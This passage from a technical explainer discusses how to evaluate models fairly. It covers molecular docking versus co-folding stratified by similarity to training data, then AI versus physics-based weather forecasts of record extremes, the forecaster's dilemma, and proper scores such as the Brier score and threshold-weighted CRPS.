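All three docking programs received the true protein structure. Smina did not learn from these families during the test, so its 24-point gap suggests that the unfamiliar complexes were harder. SigmaDock's gap is only 4 points larger than smina's, so memory can explain little of it. DiffDock-L's gap is 12 points larger than smina's, but this could be noise, since each group has 50 complexes and the margin of error of smina's gap is about 17 points.

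Subtracting smina's gap from Boltz-2's would not be valid, because Boltz-2 must also predict the protein structure. The researchers instead tested Boltz-2 with and without the related protein sequences that co-folding models normally receive, which contain information about the structure. Adding these sequences raised its successes on unfamiliar complexes from 1 to 23 out of 50 and left its successes on familiar ones at 33. Much of the original gap therefore came from the missing sequences rather than from any inherent difficulty of the unfamiliar complexes.

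Škrinjar and colleagues' docking baseline was flat, unlike the MIRAGE baseline, probably in part because the two studies used different programs and defined familiarity differently. A baseline from one benchmark may not hold for another, so evaluators should run the baseline on their own strata and count the cases in which it gives no result. In Škrinjar and colleagues' test, the program that copies the closest training pose produced no result for 19.5% of complexes with similarities below 40 but only 3.9% of those above 70. Missing results count as failures, so they account for part of that program's decline.

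*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* gives another example, with short protein chains as the ligands. On complexes chosen to differ from the training data, all the co-folding models did substantially worse than on an older test set, while the docking program HADDOCK did better, so the new complexes were not harder for every method. But similarity to the training data was not the only difference between the two sets. Proteins in the older set change shape when they bind, which caused a problem for HADDOCK that it avoided on the new set.

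### Strata that users can identify in advance

A chemist with a new ligand can't tell which Runs N' Poses similarity bin it belongs in, because calculating the similarity score requires the true pose. MIRAGE groups results by the number of known structures in the protein's family, which users can look up without knowing the pose, so they can apply those results directly.

Broster and colleagues suggest another measure that doesn't need the true pose, which is how closely a model's repeated predictions agree. Their CORE Score compares each of 25 predicted poses with the three most similar others. It is close to 1 if nearly all the poses have close matches and 0 if none do. Averaged over seven models, the top prediction was correct for 96.1% of complexes in the highest-scoring tenth and 5.8% in the lowest-scoring tenth. CORE Score also separated correct from incorrect predictions better than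 the similarity score did, with an average AUC of 0.866 against 0.771.

Agreement was especially informative when it conflicted with similarity. The top prediction was correct in 82.4% of the 205 cases with high agreement but low similarity, compared with 30.7% of the 212 cases with low agreement but high similarity. For one complex with a similarity of 4.6, every model got all 25 predictions right.

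A model can still predict the same wrong pose 25 times, so agreement among its predictions doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Agreement also can't replace similarity to the training data in a benchmark report, because it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated among new kinds of complexes. Evaluators can report success by both measures and cross-tabulate them to show how far users can trust agreement for unfamiliar complexes.

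## Scoring forecasts of extreme events

Nobody knows in advance which days will bring record heat, so evaluators can only put those days in a separate stratum afterwards. The ranking of leading weather models reversed in a 2026 study that did this, but other researchers argued that splitting the days this way had caused much of the reversal.

### Weather models on record-breaking days

Physics-based weather models solve equations that describe how the atmosphere moves. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so they might do badly in conditions more extreme than any in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

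The past weather data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather on a fine grid. A July temperature counts as a heat record if it is higher than every July value in the same grid cell from 1979 to 2017. Cold and wind records are defined similarly. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

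Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat every AI model on heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and the gap was largest in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

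The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated temperatures on record-hot days. The underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Evaluating forecasts only after disasters favors forecasters who always predict disaster, because their false alarms aren't counted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this problem after the choice it gives forecasters, who can be honest or can exaggerate the risk and look better if a disaster occurs.

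A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose the outcome is

Y = X + ε

where X is the part that forecasters can know in advance and ε is unpredictable noise. The two are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast is X. Its error is ε, so its mean squared error is 1.0. An exaggerated forecast of 1.5X has an error of ε − 0.5X and a mean squared error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

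Now take only the cases in which Y = 3. Such a high outcome usually needs both a high X and a high ε. As the two have the same variance, each contributes half on average, so X has a mean of 1.5 in these cases, with a variance of 0.5. The mean squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the forecast:

- Ideal forecast: (3 − 1.5)² + 0.5 = 2.75
- Exaggerated forecast: (3 − 2.25)² + 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.69

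The worse forecast wins. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

| True value Y | Average ideal forecast | Squared error, ideal | Squared error, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.50 | 2.13 |
| All cases | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The ideal forecast also shows both patterns that Zhang and colleagues found in the AI models. On average it falls short by half the true value, so the shortfall grows linearly with the true value even though the forecast has no cap. It also exceeds 3 in only 0.13% of cases, while the outcome exceeds 3 in 1.7%.

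The AI models in the study are deterministic, meaning they give one value instead of a range of probabilities. Their training minimises squared or absolute error, so the best single value is the mean or median of the possible outcomes. Even a flawless model of this kind would forecast too few records and underestimate bigger records by more, so these two patterns are weak evidence of a problem with extrapolation.

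The effect can be strong. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues added a constant 2.5 to a perfect forecast, which raised its mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the altered forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12 for the perfect one.

But the dilemma weakens as outcomes become easier to predict. Forecasts for the next day or two are fairly accurate, and HRES had its largest advantage on records at these short lead times. Selection by outcome is therefore unlikely to explain all of that advantage.

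### Selecting cases by the forecast

Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and try to avoid it in two ways. First, they checked how well each model predicted whether a record would occur, counting both false alarms and misses, and HRES did best. Second, they used the forecasts to select cases, taking every case in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES again had smaller errors.

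Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't reward exaggeration. In the invented example, the ideal and exaggerated forecasts both exceed 2 whenever X does. In these cases the ideal forecast has an expected squared error of 1, as it does for any X, while the exaggerated forecast has an expected squared error of 1 + X²/4, which is more than 2.

The second test is a serious answer to the objection. The operational GraphCast had trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test years, so it should have had an advantage. But the test leaves out every record that either model failed to predict, so it shows only which model was closer when both predicted a record. It doesn't measure which one gave more warnings of real records.

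A similar test on a coarser grid gave a less clear result. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with each AI model on wind records that both had forecast. The AI models had smaller errors when measured against ERA5.

### An average against a single run

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the original comparison used two different kinds of forecast. A deterministic AI model estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. HRES is a single simulated run of how the weather could develop, so it can contain extremes.

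A later study by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, shows how differently the two kinds behave. (Its second author, Zhongwei Zhang, led the original study.) These are the results for heat records over land in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one that occurred |
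|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES misses the fewest records, but about two-thirds of the heat records it predicts don't happen. An error measured only on records that did happen leaves out all of these false alarms.

HRES predicts more records because it is a single run rather than an average, but this doesn't explain why its errors on records are smaller. In the invented example, a perfect single run would be X plus a fresh draw of the noise. It would exceed 3 as often as the outcome does, but the added noise would raise its expected squared error by 1 whatever the outcome. For Y = 3, that error would be 3.75, compared with 2.75 for the ideal average. To beat an ideal average on records, a single run must contain better information or lean towards extremes.

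HRES predicts 1.52 times as many heat records as occur, so it does lean towards extremes for heat. For cold and wind the ratios are 0.95 and 0.99, close to the right number, so that explanation is less convincing there. Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other runs on more than 80% of heat records. A run that differed from the others only by chance would be warmer about half the time. So HRES is either biased towards heat compared with those runs or better informed, perhaps because of its higher resolution.

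### Scores that count every case

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by scoring every case, including those in which nothing extreme happened. This works best with forecasts that give probabilities. Weather centres usually get the probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of 50 runs exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%.

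The Brier score measures how good such a probability is. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score when their forecast p equals the true probability q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If evaluators kept only the cases in which the event happened, the score would be (1 − p)², and the best strategy would be to forecast 100% every time.

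The Brier score treats all records alike, even though breaking a record by 3 degrees is worse than breaking it by 1. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes the size into account:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here t is the threshold, such as the old record, y is the outcome, and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression being integrated is the Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed z. The integral adds these scores over all temperatures above the threshold.

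Suppose the old record is 36°C. The true chances are 70% for no record, 20% for 37°C and 10% for 39°C. An honest forecaster states these chances, while one who exaggerates states 10%, 60% and 30%.

If the temperature reaches 39°C, the honest forecast has given a 30% chance of exceeding each temperature between 36°C and 37°C, and a 10% chance for each between 37°C and 39°C. Its score is 1 × (1 − 0.3)² + 2 × (1 − 0.1)² = 2.11. The other scores follow in the same way:

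| Outcome | True chance | Honest forecast | Exaggerated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 70% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 37°C | 20% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 39°C | 10% | 2.11 | 0.99 |
| Average over records only | | 1.04 | 0.46 |
| Average over all cases | | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The exaggerated forecast looks better on the records alone but is clearly worse overall. Its Brier score over all cases is also worse, at 0.57 compared with 0.21.

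The threshold must not depend on the outcomes used to test the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues, for example, set their threshold from the weather of 1979 to 2017 and tested forecasts for 2022. This is the same precaution as fixing bin edges before seeing the scores.

A threshold-weighted score can still be a poor way to tell forecasts apart. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, it correctly ranked the perfect forecast (0.018) ahead of the spoiled one (0.575). But a forecast that ignored all current information and always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, nearly as well as the perfect forecast. The ordinary CRPS, which covers the whole range, separated the perfect and long-run forecasts more clearly (0.46 against 0.57), so evaluators should report both scores.

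### Single-value forecasts have no neutral score

Biegert and colleagues scored the same deterministic forecasts in several ways, and the ranking changed each time. HRES generally had the lowest squared error over actual records at all lead times, as in the original study.

They then used a form of squared error that covers every case but counts only the part of the error beyond the threshold. HRES was now the worst model at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. This score is also biased, because it penalizes false alarms three times as heavily as misses of the same size. If the forecast is 2 degrees above the threshold and the outcome is 2 degrees below, the penalty is 12, but if the positions are reversed, it is 4. A city more concerned about missing a heatwave than about a false alarm would want misses to be penalized more heavily.

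The third method turns each single value into probabilities, based on what happened when the model gave similar values, and scores these with the threshold-weighted CRPS. This removes any consistent tendency to predict too high or too low. HRES no longer led consistently, and the differences between models were smaller. Biegert and colleagues conclude that all four models contain roughly the same information about records, and that the rankings differ mainly because the scores penalize over- and under-prediction differently. They say HRES's lead appears specific to the error measured on actual records.

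An earlier study had used the third method on forecasts for 2020. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested. Both studies fitted the conversion to the same data they scored. The results therefore show how useful a model's output could be after correction, and the output a user gets in practice may be less useful.

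### Probabilistic models on record heat

The original study tested only deterministic models, but Zhang and a co-author, Sebastian Engelke, suspected that probabilistic AI models would have similar trouble extrapolating (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*).

Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. They used heat records over land in 2022 and scored all cases. They report the results as skill, the percentage by which a model's average score is better than the ensemble's:

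Skill = 1 − (model's average score / ensemble's average score)

At 72 hours, WeatherNext2 had a Brier skill of 24% on record heat, with a 90% interval of 23% to 26%. WeatherGen's was 21%. Both also beat the ensemble at every other lead time tested, from 12 to 120 hours.

Weather services usually correct an ensemble's known biases before they issue a forecast. A standard correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 14%, so part of the AI models' lead over the raw ensemble comes from biases that are easy to remove. WeatherNext2's Brier score was still about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's (0.76 / 0.86 = 0.88).

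The study also reports how often a record was hotter than every run in an ensemble. This happened with 39% to 45% of records for the physics-based ensemble and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2, depending on the lead time. The Brier score is better evidence, because this measure uses only actual records and so rewards forecasts that are too hot or too spread out. For example, the corrected ensemble did as well on this measure as WeatherNext2, even though it predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

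Wessel and colleagues' results cover only heat in one year, 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues studied the same year but included cold and wind. They used a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2021. Three of their four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on all three kinds of record at every lead time from two to ten days. The fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold but worse on wind.

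They also split each gain into the part from records and the part from all other cases. With ERA5 as the truth, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS for heat at 48 hours was 21% better than the ensemble's, but about 99% of this gain came from cases without a record. Its score on the records themselves was almost the same as the ensemble's. For the other three AI models, 54% to 58% of the gain came from cases without a record. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a reader who saw only the 21% might think WeatherNext 2 was much better at forecasting records.

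The split is safe here because its two parts add up to a proper score, but ranking the models by the records part alone would bring back the dilemma.

### Which data count as the truth

No thermometer network covers the whole globe, so evaluators compare forecasts with reconstructions of the weather. Two of these are ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts its forecasts. They differ considerably on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

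The 24% skill is for records in ECMWF's analysis, which WeatherNext2's developers had used to fine-tune it. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble beat both AI models on record heat at 72 hours. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext2 led again, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The station result is the most convincing of the three because none of the models was trained directly on station data. It supports a lead for the AI models on record heat, but at 72 hours that lead is smaller than 24%.

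The choice of which dataset to treat as truth also matters for the original finding. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis, which is common practice. When they scored every model against ECMWF's analysis, using the operational versions of the AI models, HRES still performed best. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts for 2020 against each dataset in turn, keeping the forecasts and selected cases the same. For heat and cold records in ERA5, at 48 hours, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against ECMWF's analysis.

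For wind, HRES had smaller errors on actual records regardless of which dataset was used as the truth. This is the best-supported part of the original result, although these cases are still selected by outcome.

### Errors binned by the true value

The same problem affects any error that evaluators bin by the true value. In the invented example, the ideal forecast's MAE is 0.56 when the true value is 0 and 1.51 when it is 3, yet the noise is equally strong everywhere and the average error is 0.80 for every value of X. A reader of the binned results would wrongly conclude that the forecast gets worse at high values and needs fixing.

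Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average number of each item it will sell in a day. That average is always above zero, so the forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing, even if the supermarket forecast every average perfectly. Forecasts for the best-selling items tend to have been too low.

Balanced MAE, which averages the errors over bins of the true value, has this problem too. With narrow bins from −4 to 4, which cover 99.5% of outcomes, it reverses the ranking in the example:

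| Forecast | Ordinary MAE | Balanced MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, X | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Exaggerated, 1.5X | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Lerch and colleagues explain that if a scoring rule gives some outcomes more weight after they occur, forecasters can improve their scores by shifting probability towards those outcomes. Balanced MAE gives extra weight to items with rare values, so it rewards predictions that lean towards those values.

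This casts some doubt on the pollution results of Puetz and colleagues, in which the training method LDS cut the balanced MAE for PM10 but made predictions of common values worse. Exaggerated predictions would have the same effect, and exaggeration lowers balanced MAE most where the inputs leave a lot of uncertainty, as they did at the top of the PM10 range. The model trained with LDS may still have learned something useful about heavy pollution, but balanced MAE can't separate that from exaggeration.

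The severity of the problem depends on how well the input determines the answer. A clear picture of 40 dots shows exactly how many there are, so a perfect model would make no errors and have no need to hedge. Binning by the true count is fairly safe in that case. Binning by the true value is much riskier for a ten-day weather forecast, where even the best model leaves a lot of uncertainty.

Tichy recommends grouping the cases by predicted value and comparing each group's average outcome with its average prediction. In the invented example, outcomes average 2 when the ideal forecast is 2, so that forecast passes. Outcomes also average 2 when the exaggerated forecast is 3, which shows that it is too high. An evaluator who needs to report results by true value can include this check alongside them. If the highest predictions pass but the predictions for the highest true values still look too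 low, noise is enough to explain the shortfall.
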